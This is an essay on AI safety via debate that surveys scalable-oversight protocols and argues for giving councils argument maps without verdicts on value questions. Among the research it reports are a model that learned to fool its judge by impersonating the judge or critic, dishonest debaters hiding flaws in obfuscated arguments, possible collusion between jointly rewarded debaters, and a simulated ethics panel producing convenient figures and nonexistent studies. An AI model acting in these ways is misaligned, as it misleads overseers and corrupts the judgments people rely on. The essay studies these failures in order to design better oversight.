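# AI Debate on Value Questions: Mapping the Arguments Instead of Declaring a Winner

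## Debate between AIs, its judge, and argument maps

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems. Two systems argue about a question, a judge decides which did better, and both systems learn from the decision. The method is meant to let people supervise systems that know more, or reason better, than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set it out at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*, and researchers at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute have since developed it.

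Most work on debate concerns questions with a right answer that the judge cannot find alone. But many questions people bring to an adviser also depend on values. Whether a city should close its centre to private cars, for example, depends partly on what the closure would do to the air and partly on how much people value cleaner air compared with what they would give up for it. A judge could still pick a winner in a debate about the closure, but there may be no agreed answer for that choice to match. One proposal would therefore keep the arguments on both sides and leave out the ruling.

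### Why people may be unable to check the answers

Developers commonly train AI systems on human ratings of their behaviour, which works as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. Some tasks people can do themselves, so the system only has to copy them. Other tasks people can't do but can recognise when done well, such as a robot turning a backflip, an example from Irving and colleagues. For still harder tasks, people can't recognise good performance either, because the behaviour is too complicated to follow or the flaw in an answer is too subtle to spot. Researchers call the problem of supervising a system under these conditions scalable oversight. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) adds that people may be unable to judge even the justification that a superhuman system offers for what it did.

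Mathematics already shows the difficulty. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results averaging about three hours of computing each, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only by reading, criticising and absorbing it, and that so large a release uses up the attention this takes. Their paper is a polemic, but the shortage of attention is real.

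The computer check doesn't remove the need for human readers either. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a Cambridge team compared OpenAI's written proof on the Navier–Stokes problem with its Lean version and found that the two did not match. The team's leader thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, so the mismatch is probably not fatal, but it took human experts to find it. Policy recommendations are harder to check than mathematics, because no program can verify them line by line.

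### The debate game

Debate sets a second AI system to look for the flaws that the judge would miss. In the version that Irving and colleagues proposed, the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
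5. The scores are zero-sum: one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss, so each tries to make its own win as likely as it can.

For step 4, Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." In their running example, the judge is a traveller choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The Alaska debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller might never have thought of the passport, but can easily follow the point once a debater raises it.

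Debate depends on a hope that Irving and colleagues state as a claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, honest debaters win, so training makes debaters honest. But if judges believe convincing falsehoods, training makes debaters better at telling them. Because human hours are expensive, a model trained to predict human decisions can score most of the debates.

### Self-play, and what the trained system does in use

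The two debaters are usually one model playing both sides. Researchers call this self-play, and it is how the program AlphaZero learned Go. The opponent is always as skilled as the model, so the game stays difficult as the model improves, without anyone having to design harder exercises.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes debate in practice. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a single Gemini model in two roles. As "Alice" it solved a mathematics problem, and as "Bob" it wrote a critique of Alice's solution. A weaker Gemini model, which the researchers never updated, read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

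The researchers also trained a model without a critic for comparison. It learned to fool the judge, most notably by inserting remarks that impersonated the judge or Bob. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its answers contained such remarks. This did not happen when Bob was present. With Bob, accuracy on fresh problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model that the researchers rewarded directly for correct answers. The gain over training without a critic was small. More usefully, accuracy held up as training went on, though only after the researchers limited the length of Bob's critiques. In early trials without a limit, Bob won nearly every game by writing at length.

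Users of a trained system don't see it debate. Irving and colleagues note that the system can stop after step 2, once it has received a question and given its answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) starts from this situation, in which one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. Some debates may continue in the background. Buhl and colleagues sketch an AI research agent that works in a sealed data centre while debates about its actions supply the scores for regular retraining. Only its finished research paper has to survive repeated debates before anyone uses it.

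The transcript, the full record of what the debaters said, is ordinarily a by-product of training that no user reads. Giving people the arguments on their own question, rather than an answer, therefore requires holding a debate when they ask it, which takes extra computing.

### The verdict and the score

Step 4 combines a verdict and a score, which can be separated. The verdict declares which answer to the question is right or better supported, and the score is the reward each debater receives. The score usually follows the verdict. If one debater defends Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge decides on Bali, the Bali debater gets the reward. The training signal, which is the information in the scores that changes how the debaters behave, then reflects the judge's opinion about holidays.

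The original proposal already allows the judge to score a debate without deciding the question. If both debaters answer "Bali", the judge still picks a winner but does not choose between destinations. A debater may also argue that nobody can answer the question with confidence, because Alaska and Bali are too unlike each other to compare. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward this argument if the debater defends it successfully, but they acknowledge that debate would be useless if pleading ignorance always won. The opponent can defeat the argument by naming an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska, even one the judge finds hard to compare, offsets.

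A debater's conduct can also raise or lower its reward. Irving and colleagues propose that the judge punish a misleading statement once the other debater exposes it, whether or not the debate answers the question. Regardless of who was right about the mathematics, Kenton and colleagues deducted reward for critiques that exceeded the word limit and gave a flat −1 to any player that failed to lay out its reasoning in the required format.

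So a judge can keep scoring debaters while declaring no answer. Whether such scores teach the debaters anything worth learning is a harder matter.

The transcript can affect a reader independently of the verdict. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), even when a debate reaches the correct verdict and contains only accurate statements, the debaters can still choose what else the judge takes in. A debater can also mislead by how they frame true evidence. Debaters would still have this freedom if the verdict were removed.

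### Value questions and considerations

A value question is one whose answer depends partly on what matters and how much, not only on facts. A consideration is a fact or principle that counts for or against an answer without settling the question alone. For example, the fact that car exhaust harms children's lungs is a consideration in favour of a car ban, but it does not settle whether to ban cars, because there are other considerations and people weigh them differently.

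Few real questions are purely about facts or purely about values. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay in the journal *Distill*, gives the example of a system that learns which statements people think are "better". These would include "rain falls from clouds", which is a fact, and "rain is good for plants", which combines a fact with a judgment about what is good. Rules about values also depend on facts. A rule that mentions gender works only if the system recognises gender correctly, and the essay cites commercial classifiers that misidentified the gender of 1% of white men and up to 34% of black women.

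The same essay predicts that some disagreements, between individuals and between cultures, will survive any amount of reflection. It advises a system that meets one to choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or to hand the question back to people for further deliberation. The second option is similar to giving people the arguments without a ruling.

Debate researchers have mostly avoided value questions because an experimenter who does not know the right answer cannot tell whether the judge found it. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the method, also titled *AI safety via debate*, left value-laden questions and biased judges to later tests. Buhl and colleagues exclude value judgments from their sketch. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports one exception among existing experiments, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when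 Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). That study used subjective questions to which neither the judge nor the debaters had a known answer, and it measured how persuasive the debaters were, not whether they were right.

Avoiding questions without a checkable answer is awkward, because they are a large part of the reason for wanting debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) says human judgment is indispensable partly because the descriptions of many tasks are subjective or fuzzy. Kenton and colleagues list "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks that most need methods like theirs, and warn that their results from mathematics may not carry over.

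### An invented debate about cars

The following example is invented, including its figures. A city council asks whether it should close the city centre to private cars. One debater answers Yes and the other No, and each makes three statements.

| No. | Debater | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | The closure would cut nitrogen dioxide in the centre by 40 per cent. Fewer residents would fall ill with asthma and heart disease. |
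| 2 | No | The 40 per cent comes from a forecast that also assumed electric buses, which the city has not bought. During last summer's trial closure, monitors recorded a fall of 15 per cent. |
| 3 | Yes | The trial ran in August, when few people commute, so 15 per cent is too low for the rest of the year. Even 15 per cent would spare children in the centre a harm they did nothing to cause. |
| 4 | No | Some disabled residents can neither walk in from the edge of the centre nor use a bus. The closure would cut them off from the hospital and from their friends, and a modest gain in other people's health does not justify that. |
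| 5 | Yes | The city could issue permits to disabled drivers and to people who drive them. They would keep their access, and the centre would keep nearly all of the cleaner air. |
| 6 | No | Permits help only those who qualify. Everyone else loses the freedom to drive to a public place without asking leave, and that freedom is worth something whatever the monitors show. |

How much pollution would fall is a question of fact. A judge who looked into the forecast could find that the Yes debater had overstated it and lower that debater's score without taking a position on the closure. This is a local verdict, a ruling on one claim that leaves the main question open. It would not bring the council much closer to a decision, because someone who cares a great deal about freedom of movement can accept the 40 per cent and still vote No, while someone who puts children's health above everything can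 accept the 15 per cent and still vote Yes. The permit scheme also mixes the two kinds of question, since how many people would qualify is a question of fact and whether it is acceptable to make people apply is a question of values.

A trained debate would probably also be less tidy than this example. Irving and colleagues expect strong debaters to pursue a single line of argument, which in theory represents all the others, and they treat a debater that switches lines as having conceded. Debaters trained that way might have used all six statements on the pollution figure, in which case the council would never have heard about disabled residents.

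An argument map is a diagram of claims, with links showing which claims support or attack others. In a map of the car debate, the health claim would support closing the centre, the claim about disabled residents would attack it, and the permit scheme would attack the claim about disabled residents. The map leaves out the order in which the debaters spoke, including who spoke last.

The proposal is to hold a debate on a value question, arrange the considerations in its transcript as an argument map, and give the map to the people who must decide, without a verdict. The idea draws on several literatures and is not an established method. Omitting the verdict is appealing because a verdict could sway readers, but it is also difficult because the debaters' scores normally depend on one. What does training lose when the judge declares no answer, and how much protection do people gain against manipulation,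 meaning influence on their judgment by means irrelevant to the merits of the question?

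## The case for declaring a winner

Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate, want a winner because nobody has time to hear every argument. Suppose a traveller asks where to spend a holiday and one system answers "Alaska". The traveller can't tell whether a better answer exists, so they add a second system that is rewarded for naming one. If the traveller can compare any two destinations, two statements are enough to find the best one without listing them all. If the first system names anything less than the best, the second names something better and wins, so the first can win only by opening with the best.

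Real comparisons are harder because options have hidden flaws, and a single statement can reverse the traveller's view, as the statements about the passport and then the expedited service did. The debate therefore continues, even if the traveller feels sure, until one debater no longer expects another statement to change the traveller's mind and resigns.

### One path through the tree

Every statement in a debate allows many replies, so the possible debates form a branching tree. Irving and colleagues argue that the reason for the correct answer is the whole tree, which is far too large to show anyone. But a single debate, which is one path through the tree, can be evidence about the rest if both debaters are strong. They compare this to Go. The best first move depends on every possible continuation, but an amateur who can't assess the moves can watch two professionals play one game and conclude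 that the winner is probably the better player. Similarly, the second debater could have attacked the answer "Alaska" in many ways and chose the attack it expected to be strongest. If that attack fails, the others probably would have failed too.

Debate leaves arguments out deliberately. Irving and colleagues write, "What we do not do is list all arguments". Their holiday debate omits, for example, that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and that Hawaii is both warm and inside the United States. A debater who defends Alaska and then switches to Hawaii loses, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this rule is unnatural in human discussion, where both sides learn from each other as they go.

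A standard debate transcript follows only one line of argument, so a reader can't tell why a consideration is missing. If disabled residents never came up in the car debate, the point may have been weak, or the No debater may have expected this particular judge not to care about it. The reason doesn't matter for picking a winner, but it matters to a council that wants to know who would be affected.

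Buhl and colleagues build the path argument into a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Theirs needs four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays well is honest most of the time.
3. The system stays honest in use.
4. The setting can tolerate the mistakes that remain.

The verdict matters most to the second claim. Its proponents imagine a computation, M, that would generate every possible argument and counterargument and have simulated human judges rule on every path through them. M would require too much computation to run. They hope that debate reaches nearly the same answers with far less computation, and that M's answers are mostly true.

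Buhl and colleagues list gaps in both halves of that hope. People may know some truths only from long experience and be unable to defend them step by step. A debater might define one word differently in two branches, and a judge who sees only the end of one branch would not notice. Judges may share a bias that extra debates won't average out. The first claim also has a gap, because nobody yet knows how to show that the debaters did not hold back good strategies during training. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

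M suggests that a verdict on a value question could mean the answer a particular judge would give after hearing everything there is to say. That is a better target than the judge's first reaction. Irving and colleagues seem to have something similar in mind when they ask whether debate can move people away from "initially wrong moral sentiments". They suggest taking questions on which people who answer alone tend to be biased, and testing whether two or three steps of debate change the bias.

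This is probably the best argument for a verdict on the car ban. But it picks out a single answer only if everyone who heard the whole tree would agree. Two councillors with different priorities might hear all of it and still vote differently, so each would have a different M. Buhl and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving value judgments out of their sketch.

### The comparison with complexity theory

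Irving and colleagues support the path argument with a comparison from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. They model the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this program can solve the problems in a class called P. If someone else proposes a solution and the program only checks it, the class grows to NP. Adding a second debater who attacks the solution enlarges the class again, and if the number of turns can grow with the question's length, it reaches PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

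For example, a weak judge can settle a debate about how many primes there are below a billion. Alice states the total and how many primes are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two smaller counts must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half the same way, and after about 30 splits they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

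Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only". The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge always applies the same rule. It also assumes that each dispute comes down to a question the judge can settle, as the prime count comes down to one number. An argument about the car ban may not reduce to such a question.

The digit-recognition experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" shows what a debater gives up by committing to an answer. The judge, a small neural network, had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Two debaters then took turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name its false digit before the first pixel, but only 74.4%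 when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. A debater that declares an answer gives its opponent something fixed to attack, while one that only contributes considerations commits itself to less. Recognizing digits is very different from debating policy, though, and these debaters chose their moves by simulating the game instead of learning to argue.

### Why one debater has to lose

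A less competitive scheme would reward both debaters whenever both behave honestly. Irving and colleagues considered and rejected this. Nobody has a definition of honesty to apply in advance, so the reward would depend on the judge's impression, and debaters rewarded together could collude on statements that sound consistent but are false. Debate relies on each debater to expose the other's mistakes, and a debater has no reason to do that if the two share a reward.

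Suppose the council asked for a list of considerations and rewarded both debaters if the list looked thorough and balanced. The Yes debater lists the forecast 40 per cent fall in pollution. The No debater knows that the forecast assumed electric buses, but says nothing because an objection would make the list look unreliable and reduce both debaters' reward. In return, the Yes debater doesn't challenge the No debater's exaggeration about disabled residents, and the council receives a tidy list with two errors.

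Zero-sum scoring also removes the incentive to collude across debates. Debaters that remember earlier games might otherwise trade favours, but Irving and colleagues point out that in a zero-sum game their best strategy is to play each debate independently.

None of this requires the judge to name the right answer. Irving and colleagues suggest a variation in which the judge gives one debater any score from −1 to 1 and the other the same score with the sign reversed. They proposed it to stop a losing debater from gambling on a misleading statement, but it also shows that their objection is to rewarding the debaters jointly. A judge who scored only the debaters' conduct, and gave them opposite scores, would meet that objection without ruling on the car ban.

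### When the winning answer is "no clear answer"

In the verdict game, a debater can win by showing that the question is too hard, so the game doesn't force an answer on every question. Sometimes this can be tested directly. Suppose the debaters have 100 moves to settle who would win a board game that may last longer than that, and one of them claims that 100 moves are too few. They then play, one side trying to finish quickly and the other trying to delay. The claim stands if the game is unfinished after 100 moves and fails otherwise.

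The claim that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare has a looser test. It fails if the opponent names an advantage of one place that nothing about the other offsets, and the judge decides whether the opponent has done so.

In the car debate, suppose one debater answers Yes and the other answers that nobody can say, because clean air and freedom have no common measure. The Yes debater starts with children's health. The opponent replies that disabled residents would lose their access to the hospital, and that a judge can't weigh this against asthma. The Yes debater proposes permits, so the opponent turns to the freedom to drive to a public place without asking permission. The Yes debater then argues that the closure would also add freedom, by letting children and others who can't drive move around the centre on their own. If the judge accepts that these two freedoms are comparable and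 that the closure adds more than it removes, the opponent has no incomparable loss left to cite, and Yes wins. But if the judge thinks that having to ask permission is a different sort of loss, the verdict is that the question has no clear answer.

Whether a judge accepts or rejects the claim that two goods can't be compared, the judge is ruling on a contested value question. A judge who thinks few goods are comparable will accept that claim far more often than one who measures all goods on a single scale.

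The warning from Irving and colleagues about pleas of ignorance applies especially to value questions, because almost any policy harms someone in a way that somebody will say can't be compared with its benefits. If the plea always won, debaters would open with it and the judge would never hear about the policy itself. If it never won, they would learn to feign confidence. Irving and colleagues add that people would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, but might not notice when a debater should have pleaded ignorance and its opponent couldn't win by pointing that out.

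### Narrowing the dispute to one claim

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes free-form debates between people that OpenAI researchers ran in 2019. The debates were over physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered the discussion away from weak points. Even very capable judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer.

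Their remedy was to make each round smaller than the last. Each debater writes an argument of two to four claims, then objects to parts of the other's. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the whole subject of the next round, and this repeats for a fixed number of rounds. The judge decides who won the last round, reading the earlier ones only for context, and that debater wins the entire debate.

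In their worked example, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The next round is about the claim that there are five primes up to 10, and the one after that is about the claim that there are two between 5 and 10. The word "between" is ambiguous, so the dishonest debater can avoid being caught. If it includes 5, the claim is true, but then 5 has been counted twice.

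Barnes and colleagues therefore let a debater question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate, before the opponent knew which part of its argument would be attacked. They call this cross-examination. The copy answers that "between" means above 5 and no higher than 10, which makes the claim false, since only 7 qualifies. In the complexity comparison, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class thought to be larger.

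All of this was designed for questions with one right answer. Barnes and colleagues looked for puzzles on which anyone who understood the problem would agree, and some candidates caused trouble when there proved to be a reasonable case for a different answer. They also told judges that exactly one debater was trying to be helpful and make true claims. In a debate about the car ban, both debaters could be doing that.

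Narrowing would also change what decides the car debate. Suppose the Yes debater relies on the 40 per cent forecast, the No debater objects, and the next round is about whether the forecast assumed electric buses. If Yes loses that round, Yes loses the debate, even though a 15 per cent fall might have been enough to justify the closure. A defender of the method would reply that a well-trained debater would have claimed only 15 per cent. That is fair, but the debaters would then dispute whether a 15 per cent fall is worth the lost freedom. They can split that question into smaller claims, but for at least one of them the judge will still have to weigh the fall against the freedom.

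### Flaws that neither debater can find

Narrowing a debate works only if the honest debater can find the flaw in the opponent's argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain obfuscation with a large number made by multiplying two secret primes. A quick test shows the number is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims it is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ten blocks, and claims that no block contains a factor. Both debaters know this is false for some block, but neither knows which. The honest debater has to guess, and the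 dishonest one then divides the chosen block into ten more. If only one block in ten is bad each time, five rounds of guessing find the error about once in 100,000 debates. In the other debates, the judge sees a claim that nobody has refuted. This undermines the path argument, because a path is evidence about the tree only when a debater who knows of a flaw can lead the judge to it.

Writing out the whole argument in steps a person can check would expose an error in it. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that the full version can be too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

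Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, a protocol in which the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, only gives each sub-claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a sub-claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that sub-claim down in the same way. A human judges the last sub-claim. The larger the error the prover correctly identifies, the more it earns. With the ten blocks, the estimator gives each a 10 per cent chance of containing a factor. The prover can't tell which block is bad either, so it will probably pick a good one, where the estimator is wrong by only ten percentage points. After a second similar round, the error is about one point, so the prover earns almost nothing for its trick.

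The drawback is that some sound arguments also lose. An estimator can defeat any argument that fails when one sub-claim is slightly doubtful, so the prover needs an argument that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable. They measure stability with a number ρ. If each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion can change with probability at most ρ × ε.

Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. Ten of the 40, or a quarter of them, would have to be wrong to erase the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 31 found that it works, one wrong study would erase the majority and ρ would be 31. Buhl and colleagues say the protocol returns no answer when a debater has only unstable arguments. That is safe but not very useful if it happens often.

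An earlier version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and they are co-authors on the July 2026 revision. The corrected guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The computation the estimator needs also grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in a round, so each round can have only a few.

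The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen went further in October 2026 with *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, with odds calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that one. He doesn't need to know which sub-claim is false. If ρ is 4 and the debate goes three levels deep, his chance of catching a false answer is at least 1 in 64, even if Alice splits each claim into 99 parts and the full tree has 970,299 endpoints. The guarantee now covers every individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does.

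Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. This leaves out arguments in which every step has to hold, as in a long mathematical proof, because there ρ equals the number of steps. They suggest that computer-checked proofs could cover those claims while debate handles evidence that doesn't depend on every step. The theorems are about idealised debaters, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave training experiments with language models to future work.

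A debate about the car ban might easily pass the sensitivity test, because it has perhaps half a dozen considerations and a judge can check all of them. A bigger problem is that the theorems assume human judgment gives one fixed answer to each question, but two councillors can sincerely disagree about what freedom of movement is worth. The October 2026 protocol also requires everyone to agree, before the debate starts, on a rule for combining answers about the sub-claims into an answer to the main question. For scientific studies, the rule might be a majority count. For the car ban, it would have to assign a weight to each consideration, and the council disagrees about those weights.

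## The case for keeping the arguments and dropping the verdict

Any judge who rules on the car ban has to decide how much freedom of movement is worth giving up for cleaner air, and the councillors asked for help because they disagree about that. There are four reasons to give them a map of the arguments instead of a verdict. These reasons come from different fields, mostly from researchers who weren't writing about AI debate, and if any one of them is wrong, the others could still hold.

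### Disagreement that outlasts the evidence

Irving, the first author of the original debate proposal, doesn't expect debate to end every disagreement. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, he and Amanda Askell predict that some disagreements would remain even if people had all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time to think, and help in avoiding their own biases, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

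If they are right, better judging won't remove the problem. Two judges who accept the same facts about the car ban could still rule differently, without either making a mistake, because they care about different things. The council's answer would then depend on which judge it hired.

The wording of a verdict makes it hard to notice which statements depend on the judge's priorities. After the car debate, a judge might write "the forecast assumed electric buses" and "the centre should close" in the same tone. The councillors can check the first statement by reading the forecast, but the second depends on priorities that it doesn't state.

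*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes a similar problem when language models interpret disputed words such as "hate speech" or "qualified". The model replaces the user's reasons with its own criteria and presents the result as neutral, which the paper calls "normative smuggling". In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district asked ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue under a law against books that depict "sex acts", instead of reviewing each book. This left ChatGPT to decide what the phrase covered.

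People and institutions also settle what ambiguous words mean, but a court gives reasons and litigants can appeal, while a model's reading usually comes with no such procedure. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also point out that one model answers a huge number of people, who may treat its polished reply as final. In an example they borrow, law school applicants used to read about the schools and visit them, and in doing so worked out what they wanted from a legal education. Once rankings became dominant, applicants could skip that work. A council given a verdict could likewise skip the argument about what its city centre is for.

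Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model must often pick one meaning to be useful. They worry only when the choice causes one of the harms they list, such as cutting short people's own deliberation. Their position therefore allows many verdicts on questions that nobody needed to deliberate about.

There is some evidence that people hand over such judgments to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, describes users who repeatedly asked whether their spending, dating or career choices were acceptable. The AI told them what they "should" and "must" do, and many adopted its standards without moral reasoning of their own. The study doesn't establish how common this is. In an experiment reported in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people received advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five, and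 it swayed them whether or not it came with an argument. So if a council received both a verdict and a list of considerations, much of the influence might well come from the verdict.

Irving and Askell's two suggestions for lasting disagreements both apply to the car ban. A second trial closure in an ordinary working month might be reasonable on either side's view. If no such action exists, the system would return the question to people, and a map is one way to do that and give them the arguments too.

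### What the verdict doesn't show

A verdict also doesn't show which arguments produced it, and two judges can reach the same one for largely different reasons. Hazem Zohny, at the Uehiro Oxford Institute, demonstrated this with simulated ethics committees in *Simulating Ethics* (2025). His system, ADEPT, has a language model play several personas, each with a written moral outlook, and records everything they say.

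The personas had to advise an English health authority that expected 58 patients who needed ventilators within 72 hours and had only 32 machines. They chose between four rules:

1. **Reassessment.** Ventilators go to the patients most likely to survive. Doctors check each patient every 48 hours and may move the machine to someone else if the patient gets much worse.
2. **Lottery.** Patients are ranked by the same survival score. If several tie for the last machine, a lottery decides, with an extra ticket for people from the most deprived areas and for front-line health staff.
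3. **No withdrawal.** Ventilators go out once, by initial score, and nobody loses one for another patient's benefit.
4. **Essential workers.** This works like reassessment, but health and infrastructure workers get an extra point.

Zohny ran two panels of six personas. Four personas sat on both, and he replaced the other two. OpenAI's o3 model played every part. The personas gave opening statements, rebutted one another and then voted in secret.

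| Persona | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery | Lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassessment | Lottery |
| Consequentialist, who counts lives and welfare | Reassessment | Lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery | No withdrawal |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery | Not present |
| Care ethicist | Lottery | Not present |
| Deontologist, who reasons from duties | Not present | No withdrawal |
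| Legal adviser | Not present | Lottery |

The lottery won 4–2 both times. In the first panel, its supporters took it to mean that nobody would lose a ventilator to another patient. The Catholic bioethicist thought that taking one away came close to intentional killing, and the care ethicist feared for the trust between families and staff. The disability-rights advocate thought the survival scores were biased against disabled people under every rule, but called the lottery the least damaging option because it took no ventilator away for someone else and its tie-break left some room for fairness. In the second panel, the legal adviser argued that moving a ventilator risked breaching the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The nurse and the consequentialist, who had both wanted reassessment, now voted for the lottery. The virtue ethicist left the lottery for the stricter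 rule against withdrawal. (Zohny's abstract counts four changed positions, but only three of the shared personas changed their votes.)

The two panels reached the same result for partly different reasons, which the results alone don't show. If English law changed to permit moving ventilators, the second panel's majority would lose one of its main reasons, while the first panel's would be unaffected. The transcripts also contain proposals that were not on the ballot. The nurse, for instance, suggested letting each patient keep a ventilator for a trial of five to seven days.

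They also expose some poor reasoning that a vote tally would have hidden. In the first debate, the consequentialist calculated that reassessment would save roughly six to nine more people than rules that never move a ventilator. In the second, it assigned figures to lawsuits, staff trauma and lost public trust, and the lottery came out ahead. Zohny found no clear explanation of where the new figures came from, and thought the reasoning looked "adaptively convenient".

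The experiment was small. Zohny ran each panel once, and the model's answers vary from run to run, so some personas might have changed their votes even if the panel's membership had stayed the same. In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, he credits the legal adviser with changing the nurse's mind, which is plausible, but a single run can't establish it. Some personas also cited studies that don't exist. o3 may also lean towards policies that sound fair, which would explain why the lottery won twice. Zohny calls ADEPT's purpose "a transparent map of a disagreement", but its panels still voted. The experiment supports keeping the arguments more strongly than it supports dropping the verdict, since a council could ask for both.

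A verdict can also depend on how readily each debater changes its judgment. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had pairs of models discuss everyday moral dilemmas and allowed them to revise their first judgments. In one pairing, Gemini changed its verdict on 41.2% of the dilemmas, and its partner did so on 0.6%. When these two models first disagreed and later agreed, they had probably settled on the partner's original verdict.

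Stubbornness is a familiar complaint about human debates, too. Boyd (2026), in *Why Debate?*, argues that wanting to win makes people stubborn, because changing their minds counts as losing. He prefers discussion, in which people work together to find the best arguments. Dropping the verdict from AI debates would only partly address his complaint. The audience would no longer have a winner to side with, but the debaters would still compete for a score.

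### Testing a view instead of receiving one

Research on decision support gives a council a reason to ask for a map of the arguments without a verdict. In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) imagines two friends with good judgment. Bluster always says what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are planning and gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise, but never gives an answer. Miller thinks most AI advice resembles Bluster's and that, for important decisions, it should resemble Prudence's, an approach he calls "evaluative AI".

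Miller's argument starts from how people treat a machine's recommendations. Some ignore good ones because they distrust the machine. Others follow bad ones because they trust it too much, which researchers call over-reliance. Explaining each recommendation doesn't reliably solve this, because many people don't read the explanations closely, and in some experiments explanations increased over-reliance. Miller thinks part of the trouble is that these explanations justify the machine's choice and do little to show that another option might be good, so they keep attention on the recommendation.

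Miller then says that skilled decision-makers usually begin with a hunch and look for evidence that would overturn it. In a study he cites of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then tested it made the best decisions. A tool that opens with its own answer interferes with this, because the person ends up examining the machine's answer instead of their own hunch.

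He illustrates the alternative with a skin-cancer tool. It starts with seven possible diagnoses and highlights three likely ones. The doctor chooses one to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma. The tool reports that the lesion's colour, scarring, position on the back and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itching and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can examine the other diagnoses in turn, and then decides which is correct. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) calls this kind of help "pre-conclusive" because it stops before the conclusion.

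Miller offers this as a proposal, and two later experiments on it had conflicting results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) found better decisions and less over-reliance, while *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement. Miller reports that only three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred Bluster, but an audience's preference is weak evidence. He also cites research in which people least liked the tools that made them think hardest.

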